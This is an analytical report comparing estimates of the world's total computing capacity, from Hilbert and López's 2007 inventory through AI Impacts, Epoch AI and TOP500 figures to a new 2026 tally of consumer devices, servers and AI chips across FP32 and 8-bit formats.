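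### Choices that move the total

Hilbert and López (2012) explain their decisions in the two-part article *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute Information*. The decision that most affects the total is how to treat application-specific chips. There are too many kinds to list, so they sampled three: microcontrollers, which run appliances and parts of cars; digital signal processors, which convert between analogue and digital signals; and GPUs, which at the time mostly drew images on screens. A sample was enough because they only wanted to show that such chips had more capacity than general-purpose computers.

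With the sample included, the world total for 2007 is 1.96 × 10^20 instructions per second, about 30 times the general-purpose figure. GPUs make up 94% of this total. A personal computer appears in both groups, since its main processor counts as general-purpose and its graphics chip as application-specific. The division would be hard to apply today because users now program GPUs directly.

As a compromise, Hilbert and López used MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, as measured by a small test program called Dhrystone 1.1. They chose it because most of the speed records from the 1980s and 1990s were in MIPS, though they accept that it favours some processor designs over others. One alternative, the SPEC benchmarks, changed too often to give a consistent series. The available speeds for supercomputers and GPUs were in FLOP/s, so they converted these to MIPS. Nearly all of the 1.96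 × 10^20 therefore depends on a conversion between two units with no fixed ratio, while most of the 6.4 × 10^18 does not.

Hilbert and López also chose to measure installed capacity rather than use. For general-purpose computers, they made a second estimate by multiplying the capacity of each kind of device by the share of the day that people spent using it. This estimate was only 6% to 9% of the installed capacity, and it changed the ranking.

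| Device | Share of installed capacity, 2007 | Share of capacity in use, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computers | 66% | 52% |
| Game consoles | 25% | 20% |
| Mobile phones | 6% | 13% |
| Servers and mainframes | 3% | 11% |
| Supercomputers | 0.3% | 4% |
| Pocket calculators | 0.03% | 0% |

Servers make up a larger share of the lower total because they were in use about a third of the time, far more than home computers. Even this total is too high as a measure of work done, since a processor is mostly idle while its owner reads a web page.

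All these figures leave out improvements in software. Making a sorting program twice as fast on the same chip has the same effect as about 18 months of hardware progress at the rate of those years. To include such gains, the researchers would have needed to know which algorithms the world's computers were running and how often, and no such statistics existed.

### Naik's extrapolation

The inventory stops in 2007, so any later figure had to be an extrapolation. Naik (2014) made one in research notes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Naik guessed that the world's computers were performing 0.1 to 10 zettaFLOP/s and could perform 10 to 1,000 zettaFLOP/s (10^22 to 10^24 FLOP/s) if they all ran at full capacity.

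Naik doesn't show how he got these ranges, but a misreading probably explains much of the second one. The notes describe the 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second of 2007 as computations "actually done", but Hilbert and López meant installed capacity. The notes also cite an estimate that people use only 0.1% to 1% of their home computers' capacity. At 1%, capacity is 100 times use, which is the ratio between Naik's two ranges. If the ratio came from this estimate, Naik took a figure that already measured full capacity and multiplied it by 100.

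Extrapolating the application-specific sample would also have given a high number. It had grown by 86% a year, and seven more years at that rate would have multiplied it by 77, to about 1.5 × 10^22. Elsewhere in the notes, Naik assumes that computing had grown only 15- to 50-fold since 2007 and multiplies the general-purpose figure by that. This gives 1 × 10^20 to 3 × 10^20, at least 30 times below the bottom of the main range.

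The notes include a warning that nobody had vetted them independently, and they contain at least one other error. They list supercomputers at 0.03% of installed capacity and pocket calculators at 0.3%. These figures seem to be swapped, because even running day and night, supercomputers with 0.03% of installed capacity could not have supplied 4% of the capacity in use.

### The spending test

In 2016 the research group AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, rejected Naik's range because the world could not have paid for so much hardware. AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity* contains the calculation, which needs only a price and a lifetime:

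yearly spending = capacity × price per FLOP/s ÷ years of service

The cheapest hardware the group knew of in 2015 was GPUs at about $3 per gigaFLOP/s (a billion FLOP/s). If they lasted three years, each gigaFLOP/s cost $1 a year. The bottom of Naik's range, 10^22 FLOP/s, is 10^13 gigaFLOP/s and would have cost $10 trillion a year. Gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, was about $80 trillion, so computing hardware would have taken up 13% of it at the bottom of the range and 1,300% at the top.

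The test is lenient because it assumes that all hardware costs as little per FLOP/s as the cheapest GPUs, although most of the world's processors cost more. It also spreads the cost evenly over three years, when in a growing market the latest year's purchases make up more than a third of the stock. A total that fails the test is therefore almost certainly too high, but one that passes may still be wrong.

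AI Impacts also made its own estimate from hardware spending. Figures for worldwide hardware spending in 2015 ranged from $300 billion to $1,500 billion. At $3 per gigaFLOP/s, that money would buy 1 × 10^20 to 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, and three years of purchases would come to 3 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21. The group thought the true figure was probably lower, by a factor of up to four, because spending had been rising and not everyone buys the cheapest hardware. But that correction would have put the bottom of the range below Hilbert and López's total for 2007, so the group raised the bottom and settled on 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s for the end of 2015.

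The spending data are poor. Statista put hardware spending at $418 billion for 2012 and $987 billion for 2013, and AI Impacts could not explain the jump. The estimate also implies that the world's capacity had grown by at most 25% a year since 2007, compared with 61% and 86% a year for the two groups of computers before 2007. AI Impacts found this surprising and had no firm explanation. It has since marked the page as out of date and possibly wrong even for 2015.

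### The same test at today's prices

The table repeats the test for both ends of Naik's range, again assuming a three-year life. It uses the central price estimates from the Nvidia revenue calculation above for the two data-centre chips, and the launch price for the gaming card. The last three rows assume a gross world product of $120 trillion.

| Hardware | Format | Price per gigaFLOP/s | Share of world product for 10^22 FLOP/s | Share for 10^24 FLOP/s |
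|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest GPUs, 2015 | Probably FP32 | $3 | 13% | 1,300% |
| Nvidia H100 at $25,600 | FP32 | $0.38 | 1.1% | 106% |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 gaming card at $1,999 | FP32 | $0.019 | 0.05% | 5% |
| Nvidia Blackwell at $37,200 | FP8 | $0.0074 | 0.02% | 2% |

A capacity of 10^22 FLOP/s was unaffordable in 2015, but with suitable chips it now costs a tiny part of world output in either format. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 have four times that capacity in FP8. An H100 is a poor choice for FP32 because most of its price is for low-precision circuits, so the gaming card is the fairer comparison with 2015. Measured with the gaming card, the price has fallen about 160-fold. The fall from $3 to the Blackwell price is about 400-fold, but part of it comes from the change to a less precise format.

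Cheaper chips have also made the test much weaker. It could no longer rule out 10^24 FLOP/s in FP8, which would cost 2% of world output, an amount governments and companies could conceivably spend. Electricity would rule it out instead, because that capacity is about 25 times that of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Those chips would need 24 to 30 gigawatts, so 10^24 FLOP/s would need at least 600 gigawatts at the same efficiency. The AI data centres that Epoch AI has identified have about 20 gigawatts.

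### AI Impacts' count of GPUs and TPUs

Seven years after the spending test, AI Impacts made a narrower estimate. AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) leaves out ordinary processors but includes the GPUs in personal computers as well as those in data centres. For GPUs, the group multiplied three numbers for each year and added up the years:

capacity from one year's sales = money spent on GPUs × FLOP/s per dollar × share still working

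Computing capacity can be estimated from spending instead of device counts. Suppose buyers spent $40 billion on GPUs in one year, each dollar bought 20 gigaFLOP/s, and 90% of the chips still work. That year's sales would add 7.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s to the total. Hilbert and López describe an earlier study of company servers that used this method and had better data on spending than on the number of machines.

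AI Impacts chose a low, a middle and a high version of each input.

| Input | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money spent on GPUs | Exponential growth before 2017, no growth from 2022 to 2023 | Slow growth before 2017, fast growth after | No growth from 2010 to 2017, exponential growth into 2023 |
| FLOP/s per dollar | Trend for machine-learning GPUs | Trend for all GPUs | Trend for the best-value GPUs |
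| Survival | Mean life of 3 years | Mean life of 6 years | Every GPU since 2010 still works |
| GPU total (FP32) | 1.40 × 10^21 | 3.95 × 10^21 | 7.71 × 10^21 |
| TPU total (bf16) | 9 × 10^18 | 2.9 × 10^19 | 6.3 × 10^19 |
| Both | 1.41 × 10^21 | 3.98 × 10^21 | 7.77 × 10^21 |

The low version assumes that GPUs last three years on average, a figure taken from the study of the Titan supercomputer. The middle version assumes six years, based on anecdotal claims on a consumer website. Both use a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, so a GPU that is four and a half years old has a 16% chance of still working in the low version and an 84% chance in the middle one. AI Impacts calls this part of the estimate "highly speculative".

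The lower end of the range uses the low version of all three inputs and the upper end uses the high version, so the range is not a probability interval. The three inputs are unlikely to all be off in the same direction, but every version uses the same market reports, so an error in those reports could put the true figure outside the range.

Those reports, sold by consulting firms, are the weakest part of the estimate because AI Impacts could not see how the firms had arrived at their figures or exactly what they had counted. A free sample of one report mentions revenue from Apple's integrated GPUs. Apple doesn't sell these separately, so AI Impacts concluded that the report probably covers GPUs built into other devices. If it covers only standalone cards, the total could be much too low. If it includes built-in GPUs, the revenue figure depends on how much of the price of a phone or laptop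 was assigned to them, and the price trends for ordinary graphics cards may not apply.

For TPUs, the group had one figure from Google, 9 × 10^18 FLOP/s at a data centre in Oklahoma. It knew of seven Google data centres with TPUs and assumed that each had the same number of chips. It then added the TPU total, in bf16 (a 16-bit format), to the GPU total, in FP32, because the two formats can represent the same range of values. A shared range does not make speeds in the two formats comparable, and the mismatch has little effect here only because TPUs make up less than 1% of the total.

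The choice of FP32 for GPUs matters far more, because an H100 adds about 15 times as much to a 16-bit total as to an FP32 total. In December 2024, AI Impacts added a note that the figures probably reflect the chips' maximum performance rather than their typical performance.

As a check, the group compared its total with the computation used to train PaLM, a Google language model from 2022. Training took 2.56 × 10^24 FLOP over 64 days, an average of 4.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 0.01% of the estimated capacity. AI Impacts found this share plausible, but it would probably have found 0.001% or 0.1% plausible too, so the check could reveal only a very large error.

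The 2023 estimate also suggests a possible explanation for the slowdown that puzzled AI Impacts in 2016. If Hilbert and López were right about GPUs in 2007, the world's GPU capacity grew only about 20-fold in the next 16 years, or 21% a year, after doubling every year from 2000 to 2007. It seems more likely that their 2007 figure was too high. Roughly a billion personal computers were in use then, so the figure implies an average of about 180 billion instructions per second for each computer's graphics chip. The fastest gaming cards of the time reached a few hundred billion FLOP/s, and most computers had far weaker graphics. The conversion from FLOP/s to MIPS may account for some of the excess.

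The general-purpose figure, by contrast, is consistent with AI Impacts' range for the end of 2015. Growing 61% a year from 6.4 × 10^18 in 2007, it would have reached about 4 × 10^20 by then. So the older inventory may estimate the capacity of ordinary computers fairly well but total capacity poorly.

### Why the inventory is hard to repeat

Hilbert's website lists a 2014 update for storage and telecommunications and a 2017 update for telecommunications, but none for computing. He and López had trusted their computing estimates least, because computer performance has no agreed measure comparable to the bit for information. Their estimates stop at 2007 because it was the last year with reliable worldwide statistics.

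Both problems have probably got worse. Processor makers now quote speeds in half a dozen number formats, and a phone may contain a main processor, a GPU and an NPU, each with its speed given in a different unit. Market research firms own much of the sales data and charge for it. Anyone repeating the inventory would also have to estimate GPU capacity properly, whereas Hilbert and López only needed to show that it was large.

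Quick inventories are easy to get wrong. In a comment on AI Impacts' 2016 page, a reader estimated the world's capacity in November 2021 at 1.5 × 10^19 to 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, mostly from 4 billion personal devices at about 3 teraFLOP/s each. But the reader had written 3 teraFLOP/s as 3 × 10^9 instead of 3 × 10^12. With the correct exponent, those devices come to 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, three times AI Impacts' best guess for all GPUs and TPUs in 2023. That is probably too high, since the 4 billion devices included phones, many of them much slower than 3 teraFLOP/s. Comparing the original estimate with Hilbert and López's total for 2007, which was higher, might have revealed the mistake.

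AI Impacts has suggested starting from the output of the world's chip factories instead, which might allow an estimate to include every microprocessor. The estimate would still need an average speed for each kind of chip, because speed per wafer differs greatly between phone processors and AI chips.

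## Counting phones, computers, consoles, cars and ordinary servers today

An inventory for 2026 multiplies the same two numbers as the one for 2007, but a typical speed is hard to estimate because devices vary so much. The fastest gaming card has more than 200 times the speed of a cheap laptop's graphics. The estimate below therefore gives low, central and high values for each class of device, in FP32 (the usual format for graphics) and in 8 bits (the usual format for AI). The central totals are 9 × 10^21 FLOP/s in FP32 and 8 × 10^22 operations per second in 8 bits. The FP32 total is several times the capacity of all the AI chips in data centres, while the 8-bit total is about equal to theirs.

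### Devices in use

Manufacturers ship about 1.25 billion smartphones a year. If each stays in use for four years, including any time with a second owner, 5 billion are in use. Network operators report more than 7 billion smartphone subscriptions, but this overstates the number of phones because many people have two subscriptions on one phone. In 2022 the WEEE Forum, an association of electronic-waste recyclers, estimated that people owned about 16 billion phones, but most of those were presumably not in use. Manufacturers also ship about 145 million tablets a year, so if each lasts five years, about 0.7 billion are in use.

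Microsoft has said that Windows runs on more than 1.4 billion active devices, and Macs and other machines bring the number of personal computers to at least 1.5 billion. Roughly 250 million of these have a separate graphics chip and belong in the gaming class, which leaves 1.25 billion with integrated graphics. The 250 million is an uncertain estimate based on yearly sales of about 35 million desktop cards and perhaps 25 million laptop chips, with a life of a little over four years.

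Sony had sold more than 90 million PlayStation 5s by the end of 2025, and Nintendo about 17 million Switch 2s. Microsoft doesn't publish sales of its current Xbox, but outside estimates put them at around 30 million. About 130 million older consoles may still be in use.

The count of cars is the least reliable. Tesla has built about 9 million cars with its own driving computer since 2019, and Chinese carmakers now fit comparable hardware to millions of cars a year. The central figure of 30 million cars with such hardware is little more than a guess. It leaves out the simple camera chips that warn of collisions in well over 100 million cars, because each performs only a few trillion operations per second.

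Ordinary servers ship at about 13 million a year and last five or six years, which gives 70 million.

### The speed of a typical device

Each device counts once in each format, at the speed of its fastest processor, because the main processor, graphics unit and NPU share one memory and one power supply and can rarely all run at full speed together. Intel added the three speeds when it advertised a 2024 laptop chip at 120 TOPS (67 from the graphics unit, 48 from the NPU and 5 from the main processor). Doing the same here would raise the FP32 total by around 15% and the 8-bit total by about a fifth, much less than the other uncertainties.

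A device that is switched on but idle counts in full, as an idle AI chip does in the data-centre total. This overstates the sustained capacity of phones, which can run at top speed for only a few minutes before they overheat.

The games shop Steam publishes good survey data on its users' gaming cards. Common models include Nvidia's GTX 1650 (3 trillion FLOP/s in FP32), RTX 3060 (12.7 trillion) and RTX 4060 (15.1 trillion). This report uses an average of 10 trillion FLOP/s per card, because Steam's users probably have better cards than other owners.

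Estimating the average for phones takes more guesswork because their AI hardware varies widely. Apple's phone chips went from about 6 TOPS in 2019 to 35 in 2023, although part of that increase seems to come from Apple quoting 16-bit speeds for earlier chips and an 8-bit speed for the 2023 one. Many cheap Android phones have almost no AI hardware. If 1.3 billion iPhones average 15 TOPS and 3.7 billion other phones average 4, the mean is about 7.

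A server's peak comes from a short formula:

peak = cores × clock speed × operations per core per cycle

With 48 cores at 2.6 GHz and 32 FP32 operations per cycle, a server reaches 4 trillion FLOP/s. Since 2023, Intel's server processors have also had matrix circuits that can do 2,048 8-bit operations per core per cycle, which would give the same server 256 TOPS. If a fifth of all servers have these circuits, that fifth provides about 85% of total server 8-bit capacity.

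Figures for car computers need the most care. Nvidia rates its Orin driving computer at 254 TOPS, but this assumes sparsity, so the dense figure is about half. Tesla's 2019 computer has two chips of 72 TOPS each. The second is there in case one fails, but both count towards peak capacity.

The first table lists the inputs in the order low / central / high.

| Class | Units in use | FP32 per device (trillion FLOP/s) | 8-bit per device (TOPS) |
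|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | 4.5 / 5 / 6 billion | 0.3 / 0.6 / 1.0 | 3 / 7 / 12 |
| Tablets | 0.5 / 0.7 / 0.9 billion | 0.3 / 0.7 / 1.2 | 2 / 6 / 12 |
| Personal computers with integrated graphics | 1.0 / 1.25 / 1.4 billion | 0.6 / 1.2 / 2.0 | 4 / 8 / 16 |
| Gaming graphics cards and laptop chips | 150 / 250 / 350 million | 6 / 10 / 14 | 35 / 70 / 110 |
| Consoles | 200 / 280 / 350 million | 4 / 5 / 5.5 | 6 / 13 / 20 |
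| Cars with driving computers | 15 / 30 / 50 million | 0.5 / 1.5 / 4 | 80 / 120 / 200 |
| Ordinary servers | 50 / 70 / 90 million | 2 / 4 / 8 | 15 / 60 / 120 |

Multiplying across gives the totals, in units of 10^21 operations per second.

| Class | FP32 low | FP32 central | FP32 high | 8-bit low | 8-bit central | 8-bit high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | 1.4 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 14 | 35 | 72 |
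| Tablets | 0.15 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1 | 4.2 | 11 |
| Personal computers with integrated graphics | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4 | 10 | 22 |
| Gaming graphics cards and laptop chips | 0.9 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 18 | 39 |
| Consoles | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 7 |
| Cars with driving computers | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 10 |
| Ordinary servers | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 4.2 | 11 |
| Supercomputers | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
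| Total | 4 | 9.3 | 18 | 27 | 79 | 170 |

The low and high totals assume that every guess is wrong in the same direction. If the errors in different classes were independent, the range would be about 7 to 13 in FP32 and 50 to 120 in 8 bits. The errors are not fully independent, because misreading NPU ratings would affect phones, tablets and laptops alike.

Gaming hardware makes up about 3% of the devices but 27% of the FP32 capacity. Among consoles, the PlayStation 5, at 10.3 trillion FLOP/s, accounts for about a third of the units in use and 70% of the FP32 speed. Sony hasn't published an 8-bit speed for it, so the central value uses its 16-bit speed and may be too low.

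These totals are compatible with the world's electricity supply. Running every device at full power would take roughly 150 gigawatts, and the world generates around 3,500 gigawatts on average. The 150-gigawatt figure is based on about 4 watts for a phone, 20 for an ordinary personal computer, 150 for a gaming card and 400 for a server.

### Supercomputers and the TOP500

The supercomputer row comes from the TOP500, a twice-yearly list that includes the combined speed of its 500 machines. The Chinese news report *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) gives the total for November 2026 as 19.57 exaFLOP/s (1.957 × 10^19), up 4.4% in six months.

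Unlike the others, this number is a measured speed, and it is in FP64. Each owner runs Linpack, a program that solves a large set of linear equations, and reports how many 64-bit operations per second the machine achieved. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) lists both the measured speed and the theoretical peak of the top ten machines, which together reached 9.9 exaFLOP/s out of a possible 14.2, or 69%. The share ranged from 51% for Aurora, a US machine built by Intel, to 82% for Fugaku in Japan. If the other 490 machines together reach a similar share of their peak, the list's theoretical peak is about 28 exaFLOP/s in FP64. Doubling that for FP32 gives the 6 × 10^19 in the table.

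The 8-bit figure is rougher because machines gain different amounts from shorter formats. Microsoft's Eagle, ranked seventh, has 14,400 H100s, judging by its core count. It scored 0.56 exaFLOP/s on Linpack, but its H100s have a combined FP8 peak of 28.5 exaFLOP/s, more than the measured FP64 speed of all 500 machines together. The top-ranked machine, LineShine in Shenzhen, has only ordinary processors and gains far less. On a version of the test that allows lower-precision arithmetic, it reached 7.92 exaFLOP/s, 3.6 times its normal score. The central value assumes that the whole list's 8-bit speed is about 20 times its FP64 peak.

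Some of this hardware is also in the data-centre count. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) reports that 276 of the 500 systems in June used accelerators, including 107 with Nvidia's Hopper chips. The double counting matters little because the whole row is less than 1% of either total.

The list has also become a poor guide to where new computing power is going. Its combined speed was 14.99 exaFLOP/s in November 2025, so it grew by 31% in a year, while Li estimates that AI chip capacity grew 2.6-fold. LineShine alone accounted for more than half of the increase in the first six months. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), only 27 systems on the November list were new, the fewest ever. Owners submit systems voluntarily, and most companies with large AI clusters have no reason to run Linpack.

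### Whether consumer hardware outranks AI chips

The AI chips sold by autumn 2026 total about 40 million H100e, or 8 × 10^22 operations per second at 8-bit precision. The central estimate for all other hardware is 7.9 × 10^22, with a range of 5 to 12 × 10^22, so neither total is clearly larger. At the end of 2025, when the AI total was half as large, the other hardware probably still had more capacity. If Li's growth rate continues, AI chips will pass even the high estimate of 1.7 × 10^23 in about a year, unless consumer hardware also speeds up a lot.

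The ranking is much clearer in FP32. Forty million H100s would have 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and the real stock of AI chips probably has less, because a GB200 counts as 2.5 H100e but is only about 1.2 times as fast as an H100 in FP32. If such chips made up half of the stock's H100e, the total would be 2.0 × 10^21, and Google's TPUs would lower it further. Phones, computers, consoles and the rest have 9.3 × 10^21, at least three times as much as the AI chips. Even the low estimate for these devices, 4 × 10^21, exceeds the AI chips' maximum of 2.7 × 10^21.

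The FP32 result holds only for full 32-bit arithmetic, and many AI programs accept the shorter TF32 format. If the whole AI stock matched the H100's TF32 speed, it would reach 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, twice the central consumer total. Gaming cards would gain little from TF32, because Nvidia gives them roughly the same speed in both formats.

The 8-bit tie also depends on counting integer and floating-point operations together. NPU ratings are for integer operations, so if only FP8 counted, nearly all phones would drop out, and the consumer total would be mostly gaming cards sold since late 2022. A hundred million of those at 130 trillion FLOP/s each would provide 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s, about a sixth of the AI total. If only integer operations counted, the AI total would shrink, because the GB300 is slow at them. No single 8-bit program could use all the capacity in both totals.

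### Epoch AI's argument from revenue

These totals seem to conflict with Epoch AI's decision to leave consumer devices out of its count because "collectively they do not seem very significant". In support, Epoch AI notes that the world spent about $800 billion on all semiconductors in 2025, while Nvidia's data-centre business alone took in about $200 billion. It also notes that data centres have recently provided close to 90% of Nvidia's revenue, which leaves little for gaming, professional and car chips.

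Nvidia's quarter of the $800 billion in chip revenue would equal a quarter of the world's FLOP/s only if every dollar bought the same speed. On that assumption, the other $600 billion would have bought three times as much computing capacity as Nvidia's customers got. That overestimates the capacity of other hardware, because more than a quarter of the $800 billion was spent on memory chips, which do no arithmetic, and much of the rest on sensors, power chips and networking. Still, the revenue figures alone don't show that consumer hardware is a minor part of the total.

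The table directly compares the speed per dollar of two Nvidia gaming cards, at their launch prices, and two Nvidia data-centre chips, at the average prices from the revenue calculation above. All speeds are for dense operations.

| Chip | Price | FP32 (billion FLOP/s per dollar) | 8-bit (billion operations/s per dollar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 gaming card | $299 | 64 | 513 |
| RTX 5090 gaming card | $1,999 | 52 | 419 |
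| H100 | $25,600 | 2.6 | 77 |
| GB200 | $37,200 | 2.2 | 134 |

At its launch price, an RTX 5090 provides 24 times as much FP32 speed per dollar as a GB200, and three times as much 8-bit speed. Buyers have often paid more. At double the launch price, it would provide 12 times as much FP32 speed per dollar and 1.6 times as much 8-bit speed.

Nvidia's own sales show how far revenue share and FLOP/s share can diverge. Of every $100 it takes in, about $90 comes from data centres. Networking takes around 18% of that, which leaves $74 for computing hardware. If the remaining $10 all came from gaming cards at these prices, gaming would provide 30% of the 8-bit speed Nvidia sells and 77% of the FP32 speed, from a tenth of the revenue. (Some of that $10 comes from professional and car chips. On the other hand, Nvidia receives only part of a card's shop price, so its gaming revenue represents more cards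 than this calculation allows.)

A single year's revenue also leaves out hardware sold in earlier years. That matters little for AI chips, but the phones, computers and consoles in use add up to four or five years of sales.

Epoch AI's other point, that dedicated AI chips are far more suitable for AI work, is better supported. Nvidia halves the FP8 speed of its gaming cards when a program adds up the results in 32 bits, as training usually requires. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 186 for a GB200, and lacks the fast links that connect the chips in an NVL72 rack. A typical phone has 6 or 8 gigabytes, which AI work would have to share with the operating system and other apps.

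The world's phones have slightly more total memory bandwidth than its AI chips. Five billion phones at 30 gigabytes per second together have 1.5 × 10^20 bytes per second, and some 30 million AI chips at 4 terabytes per second have 1.2 × 10^20. But the phones' bandwidth is spread over 5 billion separate memories, none of which can hold a leading model, with only home and mobile connections between them. Epoch AI is therefore right to leave consumer devices out of a count of capacity for frontier AI, but the revenue figures don't justify leaving them out of an estimate of the world's total FLOP/s.

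### Two earlier counts

The Chip Letter's 2023 newsletter article *Deep Thought, Deep Learning and the World's Total Computing Resources* tried to put that year's AI purchases in proportion. Its main tally used FP64 speeds throughout because they were available for most kinds of machine. The article left out servers in private data centres. It also left out consumer devices, on the grounds that using billions of them together would be impractical.

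| Hardware, 2023 | Basis | FP64 (exaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| TOP500 supercomputers | Measured, June 2023 | 5.2 |
| H100s shipped in 2023 | 550,000 at 26 trillion FLOP/s | 14 |
| Public cloud servers | 30 million at 500 billion FLOP/s | 15 |
| Older GPUs in public clouds | Judgement | Under 10 |

The Chip Letter calls the number of cloud servers "a wild guess really", but its estimate of the speed per server is probably further off. A server with 48 cores at 2.6 GHz has an FP64 peak of about 2 trillion FLOP/s, which is half its FP32 peak and four times the newsletter's figure. Many cloud servers in 2023 were smaller and older, so the newsletter's figure is perhaps two or three times too low. Correcting it would put ordinary processors well ahead of that year's H100s in 64-bit arithmetic.

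The newsletter then switched to the format H100s use for AI and found that the new chips had about 400 exaFLOP/s, eight times the cloud's existing stock. Two of the errors discussed under units explain most of that ratio. First, the H100 speed of 756 trillion FLOP/s is a TF32 figure with sparsity. The dense speed is 378 trillion, which gives the new chips 208 exaFLOP/s. Second, the newsletter only doubled the existing stock's FP64 speed, although that stock included older GPUs that can also use TF32. Ten exaFLOP/s of FP64 is about a million A100s, which would have about 160 exaFLOP/s in dense TF32, at 156 trillion FLOP/s each. Adding 30 from ordinary processors brings the existing stock to around 190 exaFLOP/s, roughly the same as the new H100s.

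The research institute of the consultancy BCG has published a count that includes consumer devices. Azhar, Candelon and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI's Impact on Computing Power*, multiplied the number of personal computers, mobile devices and servers in 2023 by the average speed of each kind. They did the same for the mainframes and minicomputers of 1971 and found that the world's computing power grew by about 60% a year between then and 2023.

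Azhar and colleagues' growth rate of 60% a year is almost the same as the 61% that Hilbert and López found for general-purpose computers from 1986 to 2007. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because even a large error in a total has little effect on a growth rate measured over 52 years. Growth of 60% a year for that long multiplies a total by about 40 billion, so if the 2023 total were ten times too high, the true rate would still be 53%. Azhar and colleagues also combined speeds in FLOP/s with speeds in instructions per second, which would be a serious flaw in a world total but barely affects the growth rate.

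If the general-purpose total for 2007 had grown 60% a year, it would reach about 5 × 10^22 instructions per second in 2026. The FP32 total of 9.3 × 10^21 implies slower growth of 47% a year, even though it includes graphics hardware that the 2007 figure mostly left out. Using the 8-bit total instead gives growth of 64% a year, but part of that comes from switching to shorter numbers.

### What volunteers' machines delivered

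These consumer figures are all peaks from specification sheets. The best measurement of what such machines can do together comes from Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move by sending small pieces of the work to volunteers' computers. When it began studying the coronavirus in early 2020, the number of participating machines rose from about 30,000 to more than a million. That April, its public counter reached 2.4 exaFLOP/s, more than the combined Linpack speed of the TOP500 machines at the time.

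The two numbers were in different units. Folding@home does most of its work in FP32, while Linpack uses FP64. The counter also showed "x86" FLOP/s, which count the operations an ordinary processor would have needed for the same work. Some functions take a graphics chip one step but an ordinary processor many. The project's researchers later estimated the peak more cautiously at about 1 exaFLOP/s, from 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million processor cores.

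If the GPUs averaged 7 trillion FLOP/s, a reasonable figure for enthusiasts' cards in 2020, their combined peak was 2.0 exaFLOP/s. The processor cores, each running at 3 GHz and 32 operations per cycle, would add about 0.5 exaFLOP/s. By this rough estimate, the machines delivered about 40% of their combined peak, similar to the share large AI training runs achieve.

Participation was far lower. Of the perhaps 250 million separate graphics chips in use worldwide, 280,000 took part, or about 0.1%, even at the height of a pandemic and with worldwide publicity. At the same participation and utilisation, the gaming cards in the table would yield about 1 exaFLOP/s today, out of a peak of 2,500. Folding@home's work also suited volunteer computing unusually well, because the project could split it into many simulations that ran for hours without exchanging data. Training a large model in the usual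 way requires the chips to share results every few seconds, and home internet connections are much too slow for that.

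## Why published totals disagree

Published totals for the world's computing capacity differ by a factor of thousands, mostly because their publishers count different things. Besides the sources already discussed, the table includes the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, and the chipmaker AMD, whose chief executive, Lisa Su, gave a world total in January 2026.

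| Source | Date of the stock | Operations per second | Hardware | Format | Peak or measured | Shipped or in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert and López | 2007 | 6.4 × 10^18 | General-purpose computers | Instructions | Benchmark speeds | In service |
| Naik | 2014 | 10^22 to 10^24 | All computers | Not stated | Peak | In service |
| AI Impacts (2016) | End of 2015 | 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 | All computers | Probably FP32 | Peak | About three years of purchases |
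| AI Impacts | Early 2023 | 4.0 × 10^21 | All GPUs, plus TPUs | FP32 and bf16 | Probably peak | Shipped, minus failures |
| CAICT | End of 2023 | 1.4 × 10^21 | Servers and supercomputers | Converted to FP32 | Mostly peak | Six years of shipments |
| Epoch AI | End of 2024 | 3.9 × 10^21 | Nvidia data-centre chips | FP16 | Peak | Running, minus failures |
| Epoch AI | End of 2025 | 4.0 × 10^22 | AI chips from the main designers | 8-bit | Peak | Shipped |
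| AMD | 2025 | Over 10^23 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| TOP500 | November 2026 | 2.0 × 10^19 | 500 supercomputers | FP64 | Measured | In service |

Any two publishers in the table differ in at least one of hardware, format and treatment of old chips, so two similar totals are no more likely to support each other than two different ones.

### Two totals of 4 × 10^21

AI Impacts' total for early 2023 and Epoch AI's total for the end of 2024 are within 2% of each other. Epoch's quarterly figures show that the match is a coincidence.

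For the first quarter of 2023, Epoch AI lists 8.4 × 10^20 FLOP/s of Nvidia's Ampere data-centre chips, 1.0 × 10^20 of the older Volta and 2.8 × 10^19 of the new Hopper. Including a few older chips, the total is 9.7 × 10^20 FLOP/s in FP16, a quarter of AI Impacts' total for the same date. But AI Impacts used FP32, in which an A100 is 16 times slower than in FP16, an H100 about 15 times and a Volta V100 about 8 times. Converted to FP32 at those ratios, Epoch AI's total falls to 6.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about 2% of AI Impacts' total.

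| Step from one total to the other | Change | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' total for early 2023 | | 3.98 × 10^21 |
| Keep only Nvidia's data-centre chips | Divide by 58 | 6.8 × 10^19 |
| Switch from FP32 to FP16 | Multiply by 14 | 9.7 × 10^20 |
| Move forward to the end of 2024 | Multiply by 4 | 3.9 × 10^21 |

The totals from AI Impacts and Epoch are similar only because their differences happen to offset each other. AI Impacts included gaming cards and built-in graphics, which Epoch left out, but Epoch used a number format that gives higher figures, and its total includes 21 more months of growth. At the end of 2023, Epoch's series stood at 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which was not close to AI Impacts' total.

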